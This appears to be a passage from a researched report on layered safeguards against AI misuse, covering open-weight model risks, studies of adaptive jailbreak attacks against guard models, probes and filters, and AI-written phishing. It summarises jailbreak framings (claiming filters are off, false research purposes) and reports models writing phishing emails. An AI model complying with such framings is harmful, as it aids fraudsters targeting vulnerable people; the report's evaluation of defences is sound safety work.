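| Account monitoring | Moonshot can do it | Moonshot cannot |
| Restricted access | Moonshot can refuse a customer | Anyone can download the weights |
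| Later improvements | Moonshot can impose them | Only if the user installs them |

The choice of training data matters more for an open-weight model because it is one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training text and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, but kept the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained with that data scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

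The removal is a weak filter. It lowered the model's score by about a tenth, leaving it able to do most of the test. According to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. General coding skill probably explains much of the remaining ability, since someone who understands how a program works is well placed to find its flaws.

The launch post also describes K3.1 Pro as a version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, that used much more computing power in the later stages of training. If Moonshot removed the data only from those later stages, the model may have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to NIST, the American standards agency. On a simulated company network, K3 completed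 an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it compared K3.1 Pro with what other models could already do. Anthropic made the same kind of comparison when it tested whether weaker models could reproduce the Amazon result. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

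Few people can run a model this large at home. It has about 3 trillion parameters, so the weights alone would take up some 1.5 terabytes of memory, even in a compact format that uses half a byte per parameter. Many users will therefore go through a hosting company, which can filter prompts, monitor accounts and turn customers away, just as a platform for a closed model can. But a fraudster can pick a host that does none of this, or rent machines and run the model himself. The company that owns the machines would normally see how much computing he uses but not what he asks. Smaller open-weight models run on an ordinary laptop without a host.

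Open-weight models also limit what the filters on closed models can achieve. If Fable refuses to help with an attack that a downloadable model can carry out, the refusal does little more than inconvenience the attacker. Fable's filters make the most difference for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. Rescorla puts the historical lag of the best Chinese models at roughly six months to a year. The gap is now much smaller on some tasks. Kimi's post reports scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. As the gap closes, a filter on a closed model protects against a given misuse for less time, unless the developers of open-weight models also withhold that ability.

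A fraudster who uses a downloaded model to write scam texts about parcels still has to get them past the bulk sender, the carrier and the phone. If he uses the model to attack the courier's computers instead, the courier may be the first party able to stop him.

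## What happens when AI safeguards are stacked and tested?

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small language model and attacked it. One safeguard, a guard model, provided almost all the protection, cutting the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference. Against another kind of attacker, the guard model barely helped, and the best safeguard was one that had made no clear difference against the first.

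### Seven safeguards and two attackers

The researchers used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that gives in to manipulation fairly easily. They repeated the tests on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily. The safeguards work in different ways:

- The guard model classifies both the prompt and the answer.
- The voting safeguard makes four slightly garbled copies of the prompt, has the model answer each one, and goes with the majority (refuse or comply).
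- The warning prompt is a system prompt that primes the model to refuse.
- Two probes read the model's internal activity, one at an early stage of its processing and one in the middle.
- The likelihood filter blocks prompts that contain text the model finds improbable.
- The anomaly filter looks for unusual text without using a model at all.

Both attackers were automated and adapted to the safeguard they faced. One searched through a median of 720 prompts per request. The other, a language model that rewrote its prompt after reading each reply, tried a median of 24.

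| Safeguard | Search attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Voting safeguard | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Warning prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

The rewriting attack had a thirtieth as many attempts as the search attack, which probably explains its lower success rates, so it is more useful to compare each safeguard with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed without it. The guard model detected manipulation in most of the search attack's prompts, whereas the rewritten requests looked innocent. A company that had tested only the search attack would have kept the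 guard model and dropped the warning prompt, even though the warning prompt cut the rewriting attack's success by two thirds.

The safeguards that failed against the search attack did block simpler attempts. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none after the search reworked them. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in a cruder attack, but none from the search.

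AI graders decided which answers were harmful. One of the researchers checked 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the AI graders. The true attack success rates may therefore be somewhat higher.

### Three meanings of "missing the same things"

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Same request:** can an attacker who adapts to each layer separately get the same requests past both?
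- **Same prompt:** when both layers check identical wording, do they both miss it?
- **Whole stack:** how many requests get past all the layers together?

Suppose the fraudster wants a model to write his parcel scam. One wording gets past the guard model, and a different wording gets past the likelihood filter. His request has now beaten each layer separately, but the guard might still catch the wording that beat the likelihood filter. To beat the whole stack, he needs one wording that gets past every layer, and some layers alter the prompt before the next one checks it. The formula given earlier for two filters applies only when both check the same prompt.

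Attacks on different safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests, which could suggest shared weaknesses, but repeated attacks on a model with no safeguards agreed about as closely. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated runs of the search attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62.

The safeguards' failures were correlated mainly because some requests are easier than others, whichever safeguard is in place. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation. The two probes were the most strongly correlated pair, but their correlation was only 0.03 above the level with no safeguard, and that level varied by 0.09 between runs. The experiment therefore could not show that the safeguards contributed to the correlation.

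To test whether the safeguards failed on the same prompts, the researchers gave each one 800 of the search attack's prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so the model answered as it would have without them. The anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. A correlation can't distinguish two filters with the same blind spot from two filters that do nothing, so the researchers recommend also testing the unprotected model on the same prompts.

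### What the whole stack let through

With all seven safeguards running, the search attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% with the guard model alone, a difference well within chance. The increase in refusals of harmless prompts was much clearer, from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with the full stack. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398. The six extra layers therefore added no measurable protection against this attack and made the system close to unusable for harmless questions that sound dangerous.

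Without the guard model, stacking helped a little. The other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

Testing the six safeguards separately made the stack look safer than it was. Those tests predicted that 47% of requests would get through the stack, because that share had beaten every safeguard individually. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the prediction and the actual result to interactions between safeguards. Chance could explain much of it too. A request counts towards the prediction only if the attacker succeeded in all six separate runs, and an attack can fail through bad luck. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. That 7-point drop is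 similar to the gaps of 7 to 9 points that the researchers found for their four pairs.

On Llama 2, all 300 search attacks on the full stack failed, but the stack also refused all 100 harmless prompts. With no safeguards, the model refused half of them. With the rest of the stack in place but no guard model, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than the 5.3% that succeeded against the warning prompt alone.

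### An attacker who tries again

Many tests use a fixed list of attack prompts, which can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tried 300 harmful prompts once each, then gave an automated attacker up to ten attempts at each prompt's goal.

Their layered defence begins by marking the user's message as data rather than instructions and adding a reminder of the model's safety obligations. After the model has answered, it rereads its own answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it judges the text harmful. The table gives the attacker's success rate on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

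| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best in every column, but on Qwen an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded almost half the time. Each model checks its own answers, so the output check is limited by that model's judgment. Testing only with fixed prompts could also have led a buyer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, marking and the reminder did equally well against those prompts, but marking failed about twice as often as the reminder when the attacker could try again.

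Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated attempts. The attacker beat the layered defence on 48 of 100 sampled goals on Qwen when it could read the model's replies, and on 41 when it could not. Making refusals less informative would therefore help little. Limiting the number of attempts would probably help more, but only a company that can link attempts to one user can do this. Multi-stage safeguards also remain vulnerable to attacks that target the whole pipeline and adapt to it.

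### What a second layer adds

On Qwen, marking alone let through 20.3% of the fixed attacks. Adding the reminder lowered that only to 18.3%, and adding the output check as well lowered it to 9.7%. Marking and the reminder both rely on the model following an extra instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the output check runs separately from that text.

The correlation between failures of marking and failures of the reminder works out at only about 0.3. Bayoumi and colleagues report that 73% of the goals the attacker achieved against marking were also achieved against the reminder, and conclude that the two defences fail on largely the same requests. But the reminder failed on 60% of all goals, so we would expect a 60% overlap even if the failures were unrelated. Because the attacker adapted to each defence separately, the result shows how often both fail on the same request,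 not on the same prompt.

The layered defence roughly doubled refusals of harmless prompts on Qwen, from 9.6% to 19.6%, and more than tripled them on Llama, from 8.0% to 25.6%. The input steps caused most of these mistaken refusals. The output check caused 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

An earlier version of the defence protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, to avoid affecting harmless users. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks. When a lightweight filter decides what a stronger one checks, the harmful prompts it misses bypass the stronger filter too.

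An output check added much less in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), which tested a filter called Jev on a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. Screening the prompts with Jev cut that to 2.4% but raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%.

In another arrangement, Jev blocked only the clearest cases and reviewed the model's answers to doubtful prompts. The review cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40, about one percentage point, and raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 4 to 10. The gain was small partly because Jev had already blocked most of the harmful prompts, leaving only 79 answers to review. Jev also decided both which prompts to block and which answers to stop, and it reviewed the answers without seeing the prompts.

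The 2.4% includes every answer to a harmful prompt, whether or not the answer itself was harmful. One of the researchers checked 40 such answers from the unprotected model and found that 34 were harmful. Nobody tried to get around Jev, so its 2.4% is comparable to the layered defence's results on fixed prompts, not to the 45%.

Checking different text with the same filter can still catch different things. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, applied Microsoft's content filter to 1,250 test conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The models had given 46 harmful answers:

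| Where the filter ran | Harmful answers shown | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | 46 | 0 |
| On the answer | 30 | 26 |
| On the prompt | 16 | 41 |
| On both | 12 | 65 |

If the two checks' misses had been unrelated, about 10 harmful answers would have got past both. In fact 12 did, which implies a correlation of only about 0.15, though this estimate is rough because it is based on 46 answers. The checks also rarely made the same mistakes on safe prompts. One blocked 26 and the other blocked 41, but only 2 of these were the same prompts, so together they blocked 65.

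Adding the prompt check to the answer check achieved less in real traffic, where harm is much rarer. When Hu and colleagues replayed about 150,000 prompts from a Microsoft product, the added check prevented about two harmful answers and wrongly blocked about 38 more safe prompts. An AI grader judged which prompts and answers were harmful because privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations.

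### Filters from different companies

Buying AI filters from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors on 1,000 items was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

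**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. For nine models with an r of 0.39, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%.

Correlated filters are more useful in a chain than Kohli's result suggests, because a chain doesn't take a majority vote. The nine models were all wrong together on only 5% of the items, while the best single model was wrong on 28%. But at least one model was wrong on 71%, so false positives might multiply if each model had a veto. The task was not safety filtering, so these percentages don't carry over directly.

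*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a different developer or architecture as weak evidence of independence, so a buyer would have to compare how the models behave. Xin, Chen and colleagues compared several filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) and found that nearly every attack technique they tried could be detected by at least one, though the filters' results differed widely. That helps a buyer only if he knows which filter he will need. Running them all would also combine their false positives.

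### Does the SMS pattern recur?

In the 2022 SMS experiment, most of the bulk senders and apps stopped nothing that the carrier had missed. Several layers also added nothing against the search attack on Vicuna, but the one strong layer, a guard model, stopped nearly everything. The best carrier in the SMS experiment stopped only 7 of 20 scams.

The idle layers also failed for different reasons. Timko and Rahman sent fixed texts, so an app that caught none of them had failed against ordinary scams. Some of the AI safeguards caught ordinary harmful requests and failed only when an attacker worked to get around them. A company therefore can't use a single test to pick the strongest layer and discard the rest, because a different layer may be strongest against another attacker.

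The effect of guardrails may also reverse when the model changes. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents operating a simulated control room. The same set of guardrails cut the attackers' success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points when the agents used GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it by about 10 points when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. One suggested explanation is that Haiku wrote more of its harmful output as ordinary prose, which guardrails designed for structured actions did not check. That could explain why the guardrails didn't help, but not why the attackers' success rate rose.

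Layers do add protection when they deal with different threats. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports 40 security failures in an unprotected AI application. Refusals removed 15 of them, all jailbreaks or leaks of the system prompt. Limits on usage and on which models the application could call removed 34, including all the jailbreaks, which the limits were not designed to prevent. Only the full stack removed the remaining six, in which the application could do more than it should.

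### No test across separate companies

In all these experiments, one team controlled every layer. The researchers could see which safeguard had blocked a request, and they knew that no request had bypassed a safeguard. The email studies found that a good filter fails when an administrator leaves open a route around it, and a laboratory test of AI safeguards can't reveal that kind of failure.

No one appears to have published a test that sends the same harmful requests through a model provider, a platform, a deployer and a distribution channel, each run by a separate company. The closest is *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Before March 2025, Unit 42 tested three unnamed cloud platforms running the same model, with every filter on its strictest setting. It used 123 jailbreak prompts that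 had worked before and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks stopped by the input filter | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Jailbreaks refused by the model, with the input filter off | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Remaining 14 stopped by the output filter | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmless prompts stopped by the input filter | 1 | 6 | 131 |

The model's own refusals stopped 89% of the jailbreaks, about as many as the two better input filters. Those two filters caught almost the same share, but Platform 3's blocked more than twenty times as many harmless prompts as the other. The output filters had little left to catch. Elsewhere, Unit 42 says they caught only two, one and no jailbreaks, apparently counting only prompts that had already got past the input filter. Its counts for Platform 1 also don't add up to 123, so small differences in the table mean little.

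This test covers layers from two companies if another company trained the model. Microsoft's test of its filter on OpenAI's models also covers two companies' layers. Neither test includes a separate deployer or a distribution channel.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which phishing emails became harder for filters such as Gmail's and Proofpoint's to detect after a language model reworded them. To learn how many such emails the model provider's safeguards and the email filters would stop together, researchers would also have to measure how often the safeguards prevent the rewording.

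## Should harmful output be stopped at the model or where it is used?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences against AI misuse should sit outside the model. Their first example is phishing. An AI-written phishing email has to pass the same filters as any other email, so evidence from those filters can be used to test their argument.

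That evidence supports them only in part. Several models wrote phishing emails on request, and a refusal rarely stops a determined fraudster. But mail filters have done worse against phishing that an AI model has reworded, and no published test appears to measure how much of it gets past a live filter in 2026.

### The argument from missing context

Suppose a fraudster asks a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she must open a link. The argument has five steps:

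1. The text is an ordinary work email. The harm comes from the web page or attachment that it leads to.
2. The model writes the email without seeing that page or attachment, and the fraudster has no reason to show it.
3. To be sure of never helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all, including honest marketing. If it refuses only some requests, it will turn away honest users and still help some fraudsters.
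4. The fraudster doesn't need a jailbreak to get this email, so making jailbreaks harder won't stop him.
5. The defence therefore belongs where the attack takes place. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists of malicious links, which work no matter who wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to other kinds of misuse. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about general biology. People spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context themselves.

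They allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject has consented. A developer can still choose to refuse all nude images. They consider that a reasonable trade-off, but say refusing all emails would be hard to justify.

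The correction shows how much depends on the harm done by mistaken refusals. If one in 1,000 requests for a parcel notice comes from a fraudster (an invented figure), refusing them all turns away 999 honest users for each fraudster. Refusing requests that openly ask for help stealing card details turns away hardly any honest users.

O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system around it or the setting in which people use it. He argues that choosing the best place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other don't help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider refusals useless. But Narayanan and Kapoor would look outside the model first, while O'Keefe would decide where to start case by case.

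Their argument is also only about the model, so a provider could accept all of it and still have plenty of moderation to do. They consider misuse far easier to catch by reviewing an account afterwards than by judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to look at, and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of what the user intended.

The second step, that the model never sees the harmful part, is weaker for AI agents. If the fraudster has one agent gather facts about the victim, write the email, build the fake page and send everything, the model has most of the context it would otherwise lack. He could avoid this by splitting the work between several accounts or models.

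### Will a model write the email?

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested both whether models would write phishing emails and whether older people would click on them. They sent 40 requests to each of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. The requests came in four groups of ten:

- open requests for a phishing email
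- requests that claimed an official purpose, such as university research
- requests that told the model its safety filters were off
- requests that didn't mention fraud, such as one for a message from a grandchild who urgently needs money

Another AI model judged whether each of the 240 replies contained phishing content. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four models complied with 70% or more of the requests in at least one group. All six models are more than a year old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

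The last group illustrates the argument from missing context. A novelist or a real grandchild might want the grandchild's message, so it is harsh to count every such answer as a failed safeguard. But one of Meta's models wrote an invitation to a free coffee at a charity event after the prompt had said that the aim was to scam people, so it had all the context it needed to refuse. The fraudster could have left out his aim, though, and the finished invitation reads like one from a real charity.

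For the second part of the study, Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 volunteers through two organisations for older people in California. Each volunteer received one to three AI-written emails. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the study. Twelve people (11%) clicked, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18%.

| Model that wrote the emails | Emails sent | Emails that led to a click |
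|---|---:|---:|
| Meta's models | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| GPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

(The rows add up to 269 emails, one more than the total that the researchers give.)

A click doesn't always lead to a loss, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the phishing more persuasive. It also didn't test mail filters.

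*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared about 18,000 phishing emails that several AI models wrote from the public Instagram posts of 200 people with 4,000 real phishing emails from an industry collection. The AI-written emails were more personal, and participants in a user study found them less suspicious. Ten posts per target were enough. Each email typically used only one or two true details about the target, and the model made up the rest.

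Commercial models usually block open requests for phishing, but the researchers got around this by changing only their prompts. They didn't send any of the emails to the targets. Much real phishing goes out in bulk with no personal details, so part of the difference probably comes from personalisation, which a patient fraudster could do by hand.

A model can produce personalised phishing 96% faster than a person, according to a finding cited in *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 papers on AI-written phishing.

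A fraudster whose request is refused can still write the email himself. Using invented figures, suppose a mail filter misses 1% of the emails he writes himself and 2% of those a model has improved. If the provider's safeguards prevent half of the improvements, the share getting through falls from 2% to 1.5%. Even perfect safeguards couldn't bring it below 1%. Halving the filter's misses instead would let through 1% of the improved emails and 0.5% of his own. Refusals could matter more than in this example if they limit how many personalised emails he can send.

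### Do mail filters catch it?

The most direct evidence on filters in everyday use dates from 2024, when *Next-Generation Phishing* tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint on phishing emails before and after a language model reworded them. All three did well on the originals but notably worse on the reworded versions. Adding reworded emails to the training data improved detectors, much as training on altered spam restored the catch rate of the SMS filter described earlier.

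The 2026 evidence suggests that the problem remains, but it comes from text comparisons and laboratory tests. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared the wording of phishing emails with that of legitimate ones. AI-written phishing was closer to legitimate email than traditional phishing was, so a filter that relies on wording is more likely to let it through. However, the researchers designed these emails to evade detection, and similarity doesn't measure how many emails a filter would miss.

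Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, including the widely used SpamAssassin and Rspamd, without retraining them. The detectors' performance depended partly on which model had written the emails and how the attacker had used it, so a filter that catches phishing emails from one model may miss those from another.

Mailbox hosts could also use an AI model to read incoming mail. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email assistants that decide whether to follow the links in a message, using 2,000 AI-written emails, half of them phishing with real malicious links. GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing emails when its system prompt put security first and 97% when the prompt stressed efficiency.

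With a more specific system prompt, the assistant caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. That false positive rate is 9,500 times the limit Microsoft promises its email customers. Prompts of this type told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. When an attacker registered one domain and used it for both, the catch rate fell by up to half. Litvak concludes that the assistant probably needs facts from outside the email, such as the domain's age.

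This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the useful evidence is often outside the wording. A language model can polish the text, but it can't give a new domain a good reputation or take a known phishing page off a blocklist. AI therefore helps a fraudster more when a filter relies more on wording. It probably helps most with messages without links, which made up at least half of the scam texts in the British 7726 reports.

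AI also weakens filters that look for copies. Heiding and Lermen point out that a fraudster can now generate thousands of different emails with the same purpose, so a fingerprint of one won't match the others.

Mail filters lack context too, since they never see the prompt. Chen and colleagues note that screening prompts can reveal a harmful intention, including one that emerges only over several exchanges. Yet of the 18 defences in their review, 15 work on the finished message and only three on the prompt. (One of the three does both.)

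### Must a filter know that AI wrote it?

Rescorla is pessimistic about stopping harmful output either at the model or where it is used. He considers it impractical to stop skilled users from misusing models, because safeguards on hosted models are only "modestly effective" and open-weight models are good enough for many purposes. At best, he writes, the safeguards force well-funded attackers to use their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He also reports that the best tools for detecting AI-generated content have extremely high error rates.

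The second problem matters less for phishing than for faked photographs. A faked photograph deceives people because they take it for a real one, so knowing that AI made it is enough to expose it. A mail filter has to recognise fraud, and knowing that AI wrote an email doesn't show that it is fraudulent, because plenty of honest businesses use AI to write their emails.

Detectors' high error rates also cast doubt on estimates of how much phishing is already written by AI. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. If that figure is roughly right, mailbox hosts' current catch rates already reflect a lot of AI-written phishing. But the true share could be much lower if the detector mistook ordinary polished prose for AI writing.

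### Limiting the damage

Since attackers will get hold of capable models and some harmful content will get through, Rescorla would put more effort into limiting the damage. His proposals depend on the harm:

- **Disinformation:** publishers and governments attach cryptographic signatures to genuine content, so that readers can check where it came from.
- **Fraud with cloned voices or faces:** phone and video services authenticate callers and show clearly when they haven't.
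- **Cyberattacks:** governments and companies first secure critical systems, such as those in hospitals and power grids, and widely used open-source software.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** authorities restrict the ingredients and look for suspicious attempts to buy them.

None of these requires anyone to recognise a harmful AI output. They would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

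Narayanan and Kapoor now make a broader case for this approach, which they call resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They think restrictions can delay the spread of these abilities by a few months at most, given open-weight models and public access to leading ones. They compare this with the early internet, when companies dealt with computer worms through better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could use a computer.

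A few months can still help if defenders use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that a new ability may favour attackers for a while. They worry most about schools, hospitals and small public agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves.

Spreading defences among many organisations also creates more places where someone can neglect them, as with the open routes around email filters that Rao and colleagues found. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they doubt that the American government is good at any of this. Restricting a few AI companies is appealing partly because it is easier to do.

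Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, such as training models to refuse harmful requests. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. Their proposal is closer to O'Keefe's position than the 2024 essay was, because it includes work at the model. They don't answer his question of how to divide the effort for a particular harm.

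### Stopping the money

An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam. The message deceived him, but his bank, the last party able to prevent the loss, declined the payment.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the most vulnerable point in the spam trade. They gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam and traced the web addresses, servers and sales networks behind them. They also placed orders with the advertised shops to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods and software in the study.

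A spammer who loses a web address can buy another cheaply within minutes. A new bank is much harder to find, because few will take such risky business and opening an account takes time. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that banks that issue customers' cards could refuse certain payments to the few banks that served the spammers.

There are also far fewer payments than messages. In the 2008 pharmacy campaign, a payment company would have had to stop only 28 orders, while mail filters would have had to stop about 350 million emails.

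Brand owners and card networks soon tried a version of this, which *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined. Investigators bought counterfeit goods to identify the seller's bank. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which could press the bank to close the seller's account. These closures badly hurt the trade where brand owners kept complaining, and some sellers went out of business.

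Others adapted by moving to new banks, no longer selling the brands whose owners complained, or checking customers more closely to keep out investigators. Those checks also put off some real buyers. As with blocked links and closed accounts, the pressure worked only while somebody kept finding the replacements.

Closing a crooked seller's payment account is suited to stopping shops that rely on card payments from willing customers. A parcel fraudster may want the card number more than the small fee, and he can use it at an honest shop. Then there is no crooked seller's account to close, and the victim's bank has to spot the suspicious purchase. If he steals a password instead, there may be no payment to stop.

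## Who has a reason to filter, and who pays when filtering fails?

A bank has a reason to check suspicious payments closely because it may have to bear the loss. The companies that carry a scam text rarely lose much. A bulk sender earns money from the texts it sends, and Twilio charges even for those it blocks. A bulk sender loses revenue immediately when it turns away a questionable customer, while other people bear the harm if it accepts one.

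Carriers have another reason to limit blocking. If a carrier blocks a bank's login code, both the bank and its customer will complain, but the victim of a missed scam is more likely to blame the fraudster than the carrier. Agarwal and colleagues report that some carriers do not block scam texts at all. They cite American losses to text scams of $470 million in 2024.

Tang and colleagues found that people who posted scam texts on Twitter often tagged the police or the impersonated company, but 71% of the reports got no reply. About 15% of the links appeared on Twitter at least a week before anyone submitted them to VirusTotal.

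A model provider is in a similar position when a fraudster uses its model. Its customers pay for answers, and an honest customer whose request is refused may switch to a competitor. The people who receive the scam texts aren't its customers. But the provider has more to lose from a serious misuse than a bulk sender has from one scam, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed.

### Leaving the work to someone else

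When several companies can stop the same harm, each may rely on the others. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), works out how much effort each party will make if it pays for its own effort but shares the benefit. Suppose party *i* gains *vᵢ* if the system works, and each unit of its effort *xᵢ* costs *cᵢ*. If the system works with probability *P*, the party can expect to gain:

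**P × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ**

Varian considers three ways in which *P* can depend on the parties' efforts, and a chain of filters can resemble any of them:

- **Total effort:** the efforts add up. Independent filters work like this, because each one stops a share of whatever the others miss.
- **Best shot:** only the greatest effort counts. This fits filters that miss the same items, where the chain is only as good as its best filter.
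- **Weakest link:** only the smallest effort counts. This fits a scammer who can look for the aggregator with the laxest checks.

In an example of the total-effort case with invented figures, a carrier and a bulk sender let through a share e⁻ˣ of scams, where *x* is their combined effort. Stopping all the scams would be worth 10 to the carrier, 2 to the bulk sender and 88 to the recipients, who can't filter the texts themselves. A unit of effort costs the carrier 2 but the bulk sender only 1, because the bulk sender knows its customers.

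A company acting for itself adds effort until the next unit costs as much as the company gains from it, which happens when v × e⁻ˣ = c. The share of scams getting through is then c/v. For the carrier this is 2/10, so it stops 80% of scams. The bulk sender would have stopped 50% on its own, but because the carrier already stops 80%, the sender would gain too little from stopping more and makes no effort.

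| Whose benefit counts | Who filters | Scams stopped |
|---|---|---:|
| Each company's own | Carrier | 80% |
| Both companies' | Bulk sender | 92% |
| Both companies' and the recipients' | Bulk sender | 99% |

The parties filter too little, and the one with the higher costs does the filtering. The result is even worse if the carrier can commit first. It would do no filtering and leave the bulk sender to stop 50% of scams. The carrier would gain 5 this way, slightly more than the 4.8 it gets from doing all the filtering itself.

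Extra layers don't solve this problem. Varian finds that when the parties are identical and their efforts add up, total effort stays the same as more join, although the ideal amount rises. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding redundancy can even make a system less reliable because of free-riding.

In the 2022 SMS experiment, three of the five bulk senders stopped nothing that T-Mobile had missed. This is consistent with free-riding on the carrier's filters, but the senders may instead have had poor filters of their own, or preferred to suspend accounts afterwards.

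### Making the cheapest preventer pay

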